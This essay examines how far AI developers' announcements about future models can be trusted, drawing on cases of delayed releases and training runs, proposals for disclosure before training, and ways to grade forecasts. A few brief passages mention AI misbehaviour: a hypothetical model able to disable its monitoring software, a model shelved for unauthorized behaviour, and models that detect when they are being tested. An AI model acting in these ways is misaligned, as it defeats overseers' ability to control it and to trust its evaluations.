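# How reliable are AI developers' voluntary statements about systems they plan to build?

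## What developers disclose about systems they have not yet built

In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published target dates for two systems it had not built. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026. The company planned to follow it with a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

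A forward-looking disclosure is a published statement about a system, training run, capability, risk or safeguard that does not yet exist. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models make such statements in blog posts, interviews and policy documents. A retrospective report, by contrast, describes something the company has already built, done or measured. The usual example is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model and which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as a description of an AI system's properties and risk profile. An outsider with access to the model can start checking a system card on the day it appears, but cannot check a forward-looking disclosure until the thing it describes exists. By then the company may have changed the plan or loosened the target.

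A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and which safeguards it will add at each capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the Risk Report, a recurring assessment of the overall risk from its models. It introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated, non-binding goals, the same month.

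The record of forward-looking statements about AI is short, and mostly it is the companies themselves that have announced whether their statements came true.

### The stages of making a model

A frontier model begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage of a training run. A very large network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text and code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Before pretraining starts, the company knows the start date, which hardware and data it will use, and which building it will use. It can also estimate how well the finished network will predict text by using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier models that relate prediction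 error to computing power and data.

It is harder to predict what the network will be able to do. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that it could not have been obvious to anyone that abilities such as step-by-step reasoning would appear at the levels of prediction error where they did.

Post-training follows pretraining. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from this stage. This makes any forecast a company makes before pretraining less reliable, because much of the model's ability will depend on work that has not started. A company that waits until pretraining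 is over has less to guess. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that pretraining of a model codenamed "Spud" was complete and that he expected a "very strong model" within "a few weeks". The memo was internal and reached the public through the press (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*), so it is not strictly a disclosure, but it shows that a company at that point may be forecasting only weeks ahead.

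Staff use a new model inside the company for weeks or months before release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that developers increasingly use internal models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. A company can say in advance when staff will get access, what they will use the model for and how that use will be monitored. Anthropic did a little of this in November 2026, when it said it would try waiting 14 days before using new advanced models to improve later ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

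Companies talk most about release, which is the last stage. By then the model exists, and only the date, the terms of access and perhaps some of the safeguards are still to come. An announced release date is of limited help to someone worried about internal use, since the company may already have been using the model for weeks.

### Plans, forecasts and commitments

A company can change its plans. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had meant to start its next pretraining run in November 2026 but then moved the start to January.

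In a forecast, a company states what it expects to happen, whether or not it controls the outcome. Google, for example, warned in 2025 that its Gemini models could reach a "critical capability level" for cybersecurity in the "next few months" (quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*).

When a company makes a commitment, it binds itself to act. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). In it, the company committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Many commitments apply only under certain conditions. In its framework, for instance, Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk.

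Real statements tend to mix the three. OpenAI controlled how many people and chips it assigned to its "research intern", but not whether the research would work, so its date was partly a plan and partly a forecast. There is also no agreed test for what counts as an intern, so anyone judging whether the statement came true has to define the term first, and OpenAI is best placed to do that.

### What to share before training, and with whom

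In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess risks "before and during training" and to disclose publicly how they do so, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases, they would share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. The text does not specify which facts companies should publish and which they may share only with those actors.

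In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) discusses eight items of information and who should receive each. The table lists these items, the audience he thinks is right for each, and what developers had published in advance as of late 2026.

| Item, before the run starts | Audience, according to Belfield | What developers publish in advance |
|---|---|---|
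| Start and end dates | Public benefit large, commercial cost real; he leaves the balance open | Now and then a start month; seldom an end date |
| Computing power, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) | Open, for the same reasons | Rarely anything; outsiders estimate |
| Description of the pretraining data | Open; companies also fear copyright suits | Very little, even after release |
| Expected capability and risk level | Open | Loose warnings that a threshold is near |
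| How the company will monitor the model during training | Public, minus details that expose weaknesses | General testing schedules in safety frameworks |
| Location, ownership, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Public where safe, otherwise governments | Some large data-centre projects |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Public: whether security meets the company's commitments. Governments: the details | General standards in safety frameworks |
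| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Public | Mostly afterwards, in system cards |

Belfield sees much of the value in comparing the first four items with one another. Computing power is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. If a company announced that it would run 50,000 chips for 90 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the same company forecast a model no more capable than one it had trained with a tenth of that total, outsiders would have reason to ask why. Belfield thinks that when the items agree, others can have more confidence in each of them.

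That only checks consistency, so a company could pass by publishing four numbers that fit together but are all wrong. The check also becomes less useful as more of a model's ability comes from post-training. Belfield acknowledges that scaling laws are not an exact science and that surprises will happen, so he wants the monitoring plan published too.

Belfield takes three objections to disclosure seriously. The first is that it is a burden, and he answers that companies already hold all this information and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of what the training run costs. The second is security. He would give the public the conclusion and governments the details, and he doubts that the location of a very large cluster can stay secret anyway, since its gas turbines are visible to satellites. The third, commercial objection is harder to answer, because competitors could use a start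 date and a compute figure to estimate when a rival model will arrive and how good it may be. Belfield says that costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another", but he does not weigh them for the most contested items.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that developers report information on "current and upcoming training runs" to governments only. This covers the model's architecture, computing power, data and training objectives. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues expect companies to withhold information for fear of rivals, bad publicity, lawsuits or being the only one to report. Under a voluntary scheme, they suggest removing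 names from some reports and having companies pay a deposit, returned in instalments as they report in good faith. If reporting became law, they would add penalties for misreporting and safe harbors against liability.

Confidential reporting deals with most of the commercial objection, but if only a government agency holds the original statement, only that agency can check whether the developer kept to it. This weakens one of Belfield's main reasons for disclosure before training, which is that people can later ask "did the company follow through with what they said they would do?" *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes government involvement further, from compulsory notice of planned runs to risk assessments and perhaps approval in advance.

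### How much of this companies publish today

Companies withhold much even about models they have finished. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 index used rewritten criteria and added new companies. Training data and computing power were among the least disclosed topics, and AI21 Labs published its computing figures in 2024 but not in 2025. For future models, outsiders rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

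Disclosure about expected capability has changed the most. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Most of the release was retrospective. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 produced striking results in mathematics. The forward-looking part was Pachocki's expectation of further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know which ones. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* recounts that Microsoft then published a score for its own model. Anthropic had not, and Mowshowitz thinks this may be because of the legal limits on a company that has just sold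 shares to the public.

The natural way to check developers' forward-looking reports is to compare them with their retrospective ones, but those are sometimes late or never published. Transformer notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

### Why outsiders want notice, and what "voluntary" means

The most obvious reason to want advance disclosure is that it gives others time to prepare. If a model is about to make it easier to build a biological weapon or break into a network, biosecurity experts and cyber agencies would like to know before it is in use. Testers need notice too, and Belfield points out that government AI safety institutes could have staff free when training ends if they knew the date. Bengio and colleagues report that testing is also getting harder because models more often distinguish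 a test from real use.

Legislators face a slower version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for good evidence can leave people unprotected. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts failed to address the general-purpose models that soon dominated the field.

By late 2026, some developers wanted notice of one another's plans. Amodei had called in September for companies to coordinate on the pace of development. Pachocki proposed shared limits that no developer would cross until monitoring improved, but Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, observed that he named neither a first limit nor a date. A company that holds back because of a rival's stated plans needs some reason to believe them. This is why Amodei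 is interested in embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He says they could check whether a company follows the practices it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit them, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the access so far falls short of an employee's.

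Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice now cover some of what developers disclose about systems they have not yet built, including plans for managing the risks of internal use, so these disclosures are not all strictly voluntary. Companies still mostly decide what to tell the public about their next training run, such as its date, size or likely abilities. Safety frameworks are partly voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, but the company writes the contents, so a promise it was free not to make can become legally binding. A company can also keep its voluntary commitments separate from the framework the law requires. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it.

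## What it means for a statement about the future to be reliable

When a company makes a promise, in a legally required framework or in a blog post, someone eventually has to decide whether the company kept it. People disagree about this partly because they mean different things by "reliable". Some mean that the company believed what it said, and others mean that what it said came true. Statisticians use the word more narrowly. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that "reliability" is an older name for calibration in forecast scoring. It helps to separate five properties, because a statement can have some of them without the others.

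### Five properties

A statement is honest when made if the people making it believed it, were as confident as they sounded, and had checked with colleagues who would know. The checking matters because a chief executive who announces a June release without asking the engineers may sincerely believe in a date that the engineers doubt. *Truthful AI* (2021), which is about AI systems rather than their makers, calls a statement a "negligent falsehood" if it is too likely to be false and the speaker could have realised this. Outsiders can seldom check honesty. Brooks and Doswell (1996), writing about weather forecasts, list the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement as one of three kinds of goodness, but say they cannot assess it.

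A statement is accurate in outcome if the event happened as originally described and by the original date. A statement can fail this test even if the developer honestly described its plan. Suppose a developer announces in January that it will start a training run in June, and it has already ordered the chips. If the supplier delivers late and the run starts in September, the statement was inaccurate.

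Some statements about the future are too vague to fail, such as "We will keep strengthening our safeguards as our models improve." These should be left ungraded rather than given a pass. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into this vagueness in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which graded sixteen companies on eight commitments first agreed in 2023. The text of the commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers split it into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in the companies' own documents. The average score was 53%. But one question was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and the grader still had to decide what counts as empowering them. A company could also get a zero for something it had done but published nothing about.

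Calibration is a property of a set of statements. A company is calibrated if about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen, about 90% of the things it calls 90% likely happen, and so on. Statements can be calibrated without being useful. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions help people plan for rain.

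A statement is complete if it includes everything the company knew at the time that a reader would need to avoid drawing a false conclusion from it. Suppose a developer, asked about its plans for the summer, says it will train a small model for phones. It does, but in the same month it also starts the largest training run in its history. The answer was true but left out the more important run. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court calls this a half-truth and distinguishes it from a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing. Opinions can be half-truths too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Court held that an opinion may imply facts about the inquiry behind it. By that logic, "we believe our next model will stay below the threshold" misleads if nobody at the company has looked into it, but not merely because the company left out one fact it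 knew that pointed the other way.

Under this definition, a developer that publishes nothing can never be incomplete. Anyone comparing developers therefore has to count silence separately, or the most secretive company will have the cleanest record.

Finally, a company keeps a statement up to date if it promptly publishes any change of plan or expectation and leaves the original wording where readers can find it. The developer with the late chips could have done this in April, when the supplier first warned of a delay. If it said nothing until September, it missed its planned date and also failed to update its statement, and I suspect the silence did more harm than the delay to a testing institute that had set aside staff for the summer.

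### Hard cases

Companies often move a deadline before it falls due. In May 2026, ten days before one security milestone was due, Anthropic moved it from 15 May to 30 September and gave its reasons in the update log of its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). A change like this counts as both good updating and a miss on the original date. The new date is graded separately, as a new statement. If it replaced the old one, a company that always moved its deadlines in time would never be graded as missing one.

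Companies also often do most of what they said they would. In October 2026 Anthropic declared that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of that project, but added that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. "Broadly" may be fair, but Anthropic decided both which components were substantive and whether it had achieved them. It is better to split the original wording into parts and grade each one, much as Wang and colleagues did. They concede that yes-or-no grades lose information, but a result such as "three parts of four" is still more informative than "broadly".

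Reliability is harder to define for forecasts that change what they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change how people act and so invalidate itself. In response, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after everyone has read it (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

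Suppose a developer privately thinks its next model has a 0.9 chance of being the best in the world on release. If the developer publishes a probability p, rivals speed up, and a higher p makes them speed up more, so the real chance becomes 0.9 − 0.5p. Publishing 0.9 cuts the real chance to 0.45. Publishing 0.6 makes it 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so 0.6 is the only forecast that matches the real chance after it is published.

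Continuity can fail, for instance when a regulator acts only above a cut-off. Suppose a government restricts access to a model whenever the developer puts the chance of a serious cyberattack above one half, and that the attack happens if and only if access is unrestricted. Then a forecast above one half prevents the attack and any other forecast allows it, so no forecast is right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) analyze the same problem using Covid-19 cases and social distancing in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They propose a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the cyberattack example, the developer would forecast an attack if access stays open and no attack if the government restricts it. This works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision. If a developer's warning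 prompts a restriction and no attack follows, that doesn't show the warning was wrong, provided the developer wrote down the condition.

The condition in a conditional statement may never arise. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about the conditions that can occur once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those that cannot. Nobody can observe whether a forecast is counterfactually correct. If a developer promises to pause training should a model cross some threshold, and no model crosses it, the developer has not broken the promise, but it has not shown that it would pause either, so the promise should be graded "untested". Conditional promises are harder to assess when the company itself decides whether the condition has arisen. Anthropic promises certain protections against biological and chemical weapons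 "if and when we determine" that its models have become dangerous enough, so an outsider would have to assess the determination as well as the protections.

### Does a change made for safety reasons count against a company?

A developer might announce a model for release in March, learn from tests in February that the model can switch off the software that monitors it, and cancel the release.

There is a decent case for counting this as a failure. People who relied on the March date were let down, whatever the reason. The company also knew in advance that a model might fail its tests, so a well-calibrated company would have sounded less sure about March. And outsiders usually cannot verify the reason, while a company whose model is merely disappointing, or whose chips are late, has an obvious motive to cite safety. Forecasters in general are good at finding excuses. According to a summary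 by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, Philip Tetlock's book on expert judgement catalogues the defences experts use after a failed forecast, such as that they were only off on timing, that it was a close call, or that they had bad luck.

Releasing a dangerous model to meet a date is much worse than missing the date. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictor who can influence events can be right either by learning what will happen or by steering events towards the prediction. Developers have a great deal of power to steer events. If outsiders judge them only on whether they meet their dates, the easiest way for them to look reliable is to cut testing short.

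Grading statements instead of companies resolves most of the disagreement. The record should show that the March date was wrong. If the company had also committed not to release a model that failed such a test, the record should show that it kept that commitment, at some sacrifice. A developer that wants credit for caution can write the condition into the original statement ("in March, if the model passes these tests"), so that a cancelled release is consistent with what it said. A safety reason first given after the company misses the date deserves less credit, unless the company publishes the test results.

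Anthropic's roadmap contains a version of this distinction. The company reserves the right to change its goals but says it will try not to weaken them "because we simply can't execute". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and that "public goals" the company can revise are not commitments. He is right about the goals, but it is still possible to track how accurate they turn out to be.

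### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade weather forecasters in a way that gave them no reason to state anything but their real opinion. In its usual modern form, his score for a yes-or-no forecast is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

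Suppose a developer makes two statements. It gives a 0.9 chance that it will start a training run by March, and it does, which scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. It gives a 0.6 chance that a new safeguard will be ready by June, and it is not, which scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The mean score is 0.185. Answering 0.5 to everything would score 0.25, so the developer did only slightly better than that. The two rain forecasters score 0 and 0.25, a difference that calibration alone does not show.

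This rule penalizes exaggeration. If the developer believes that the chance is 0.6 and says so, its expected score is 0.24. If it says 0.9 to impress investors, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. The best expected score always comes from stating one's true belief. A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the Brier score as its first example.

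The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that when it does, ordinary scoring rules generally no longer provide that guarantee. In the example of the rivals who speed up, the correct forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, but publishing 0.575 would lower it to about 0.239, a trivial improvement. The gain would be much larger for a company that can make its forecasts come true.

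A bigger problem in practice is that companies can withdraw statements. If the invented developer drops its safeguard goal in May and nobody scores it, the developer's only remaining score is 0.01, and a mediocre record becomes nearly perfect. The table shows the same effect for a developer that makes ten statements at 0.8 and fails on four of them.

| Misses withdrawn before scoring | Statements left | Share that came true | Mean Brier score |
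|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60% | 0.28 |
| One | 9 | 67% | 0.24 |
| Three | 7 | 86% | 0.13 |
| All four | 6 | 100% | 0.04 |

When all ten statements are scored, the developer is overconfident and scores worse than someone who always gives a probability of 0.5. After it withdraws three misses, it appears slightly underconfident. Scoring withdrawn statements on their original dates, like any others, corrects this, but only if someone has kept copies.

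AI developers seldom give probabilities. Anthropic attaches phrases such as "moderate confidence" to its roadmap goals, which is more than most companies do, but a grader has to turn the phrase into a number. That choice can change the score substantially. If the company meets a goal, reading the phrase as 0.6 gives a Brier score of 0.16, while reading it as 0.75 gives 0.06 (lower is better).

### Why a handful of statements is not enough

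Five results are hardly enough to distinguish a well-calibrated developer from an overconfident one. Suppose that a developer makes five statements, each with 80% confidence. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer will come true, which would make it look overconfident. A developer whose true success rate was only 60% would still get at least four right about 34% of the time, and so appear well calibrated.

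Having more statements makes it easier to tell the two developers apart. With 50, the calibrated developer should get about 40 right and the overconfident one about 30, a difference that chance would rarely hide. The number needed depends on the kind of error one is looking for. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) reports simulations in which a calibration test worked well with 50 forecasts in one example, but in another was weak with 50 and satisfactory with 200. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands and concluded only that they "suggest" a relationship between the stated probabilities and the rain.

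These calculations also treat statements as independent of one another, but an AI developer's statements are not. One late delivery of chips can delay a training run, the safety tests that follow it and the release, so three misses can have a single cause. In October 2026, the archive of finished and retired goals on Anthropic's roadmap held five goals, too few to show whether the company meets goals it holds with "moderate confidence" about as often as that phrase implies.

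### A rule for grading AI developers' statements

Developers have made few such statements and attached probabilities to almost none of them, so an average score for each developer would be falsely precise. A record of each statement is more useful, and it needs five entries.

| Entry | How to fill it in | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Word for word, with any condition or stated confidence | "We will complete an outside security review by 1 June" |
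| Original date | When the company made the statement and when it fell due | Made 10 January, due 1 June |
| Outcome | Met, partly met, late, missed, untested, or too vague to grade | Late: completed 20 August |
| Who judged it | The company, a named outsider, or anyone using public evidence | The company, which did not publish the review |
| Change announced | Whether and when the company announced a change, and its reason | Yes, on 25 May, citing a shortage of staff |

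When a company revises a goal, the new version is recorded separately and the original is still assessed. If the company drops a goal, it counts as missed on its original date, unless the original wording included a condition that was not met or the goal was achieved anyway.

The entry for who judged the outcome needs the most care, because AI companies usually judge their own. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive mentioned above, preserves earlier wordings, target dates and levels of confidence, which are most of what a grader needs. It also shows the limits of self-grading. Anthropic marks the security project as completed on 30 September, the due date, but announced this only on 19 October. The project may well have finished on time, but outsiders can confirm only the announcement date and have just the company's word for the completion date.

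## Announced training runs and release dates

Announced release dates are among the easiest forward-looking statements to check, because anyone can see whether the model came out. The start of a training run is much harder to check because it happens inside the company, and outsiders may hear of it months later or not at all.

The table lists dated plans that Anthropic or OpenAI changed between 2024 and 2026. It also lists any other date the company gave in the same announcement and any new date that replaced the old one, so it includes some plans that the company kept.

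| Statement | Due | Outcome | Reason the company gave | Time until it announced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024: Claude 3.5 Haiku will come "later this year" | End of 2024 | Met, in October | | No change |
| Anthropic, June 2024: Claude 3.5 Opus will come "later this year" | End of 2024 | Missed | Apparently none | About five months |
| OpenAI, spring 2025: a model anyone can download | End of June 2025 | Late, in August | Unexpected research progress | Two months or so at most |
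| OpenAI, June 2025: the same model, "later this summer" | Summer 2025 | Met, in August | | No change |
| OpenAI: the same model, in a particular week of July | Mid-July 2025 | Not graded | More safety tests | OpenAI gave the week only when it dropped it |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Shelved in September | Unauthorized behaviour by the model | Unclear when or whether OpenAI published the date |
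| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November 2026 | Not graded | A higher standard of safety and security | Anthropic seems to have given the month only when it dropped it |
| Anthropic, 30 November 2026: the same pretraining run | January 2027 | Not yet due | | |

Four of these dates were public in advance and have now passed. The companies met two, were late for one and missed one. These counts can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the table started from plans that changed and on-time releases are seldom reported as kept promises. The table also omits Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The two dates that the companies met were loose, since a company that says "later this year" in June has about six months to deliver.

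### Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and said that a smaller one, Haiku, and a larger one, Opus, would follow that year. Haiku came out in October, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts, but Opus did not. In November Amodei said only that Opus would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder, and by December Anthropic had removed the words "later this year" from its model page.

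Amodei did signal the change before the deadline, but he gave no new date. The company also removed the old wording, which made it harder to check what it had promised.

Outsiders gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, and both Bloomberg and The Information reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all been disappointed by their recent large training runs. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, claimed that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it performed well. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept the model for internal use and used it to write training data for Sonnet and score Sonnet's answers.

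The second explanation makes commercial sense. Understanding AI points out that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the company could transfer most of the large model's ability to the cheaper one, it had little reason to sell the large one. Neither explanation came from Anthropic, so the cause of the best-known missed date of 2024 remains unconfirmed.

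If SemiAnalysis is right, Anthropic built the model it had said it would build and changed only its plan to sell it. People waiting for the release would have concluded that the model was not ready, even though Anthropic's staff were already using it.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot take them back. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI announced its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

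OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model by the end of June. Altman then moved the release to "later this summer", saying that the research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 12 July he postponed it again, writing that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and was not sure how long this would take. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August.

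OpenAI missed only one publicly stated release target for the model. It missed June by about five weeks, but released the model within the summer, as Altman had said it would after the first delay. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* counted the July postponement as a second delay, which is a fair description of what happened inside OpenAI. However, the July week was a tighter internal target that Altman disclosed in the same post that abandoned it.

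The July post gave no new date, so it was of little use to a software firm planning to build on the model. It was probably still the right thing to write, because Altman did not know how long the tests would take, and a guess would have put pressure on the people running them.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The essay also proposes legislation. StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage on the delay in full.

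Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Alignment is roughly how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. The security work mainly aims to prevent theft of the model's weights. He said the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

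He described in some detail how the company was using the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security from the teams that make models more capable. It was now moving more than 100 others, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Mathur adds that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that it was also replacing outside software with its own and cleaning up the data and exercises it uses to train its models.

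Some work on new capabilities continues. Amodei said in a footnote that Anthropic had not paused its smaller-scale research, which would let it "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". So a run that starts six weeks late should produce a model less than six weeks late, though he did not say how much less. Customers keep the models they already have, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

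Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. This has some outside support. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, which Anthropic had invited to review internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay in late 2026 set Anthropic back on such tasks about as much as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

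#### The condition for a longer delay

Anthropic has written that it will postpone the run further if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company deserves credit for stating this in advance.

Almost any outcome would be consistent with what Amodei wrote. Anthropic will have kept its plan if the run starts in January, and followed its condition if the run starts in March because security is not good enough. The statement would be false only if the run started late for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips, or if it went ahead while the company was dissatisfied with the security or the alignment. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, because Amodei published no test that the security or the alignment has to pass. Only Anthropic and those it gives access will even be able to see when the run starts.

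#### Whether the November date was public

The month seems to have become public only in the essay that replaced it. Anthropic had mentioned a delay earlier, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. There it said that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights and its intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not say when the delay occurred or which model it affected.

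This may well be the same delay, since the length and the security reason match. If so, the public learned of the delay five weeks before it learned the dates. If not, Anthropic has had two delays, and the dates of one are still unknown.

Anthropic had apparently said nothing publicly about November, so it did not break a public promise or publish an incomplete one. A company that made the same decision after announcing a November start in September would have missed an announced date.

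The silence also makes the delay harder to verify, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original start date, and its account is vague. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, the run was due to start on 20 November or later, whereas a start planned for the beginning of November would make the delay at least eight weeks. There is no sign that Anthropic misstated its original plan, but a company that wanted to look cautious could name an ambitious start date afterwards and take credit for the delay.

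A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, writing as Archimedes, raised a related doubt: Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models, and so would have spent these weeks and chips on post-training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, answered that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. That is a reasonable answer if Anthropic was lying outright. It is less convincing if the company did postpone the run but had little to lose by waiting, because an employee would then have nothing to expose. The doubt would be much weaker if Anthropic had published the November date while it still intended to keep it.

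Amodei described a later start for a training run that had not begun, though some headlines called the delay a pause or a halt.

#### Releases and the 14-day wait

Anthropic had also held back finished models. Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, automatic filters that detect dangerous requests, and had limited the internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* presents the pause as still in force. Rojas describes it in the past tense, which fits better with the two models released on 9 November. Outsiders don't know when the pause began or which model was restricted, so they cannot work out how long either restriction lasted.

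The essay also announced that Anthropic has a new plan to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is meant to slow the process by which AI models help build their successors, and to give researchers time to study each model first. Amodei called it an experiment that the company could extend, and acknowledged that it is much shorter than the 60 days or more that he wants the law to require. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

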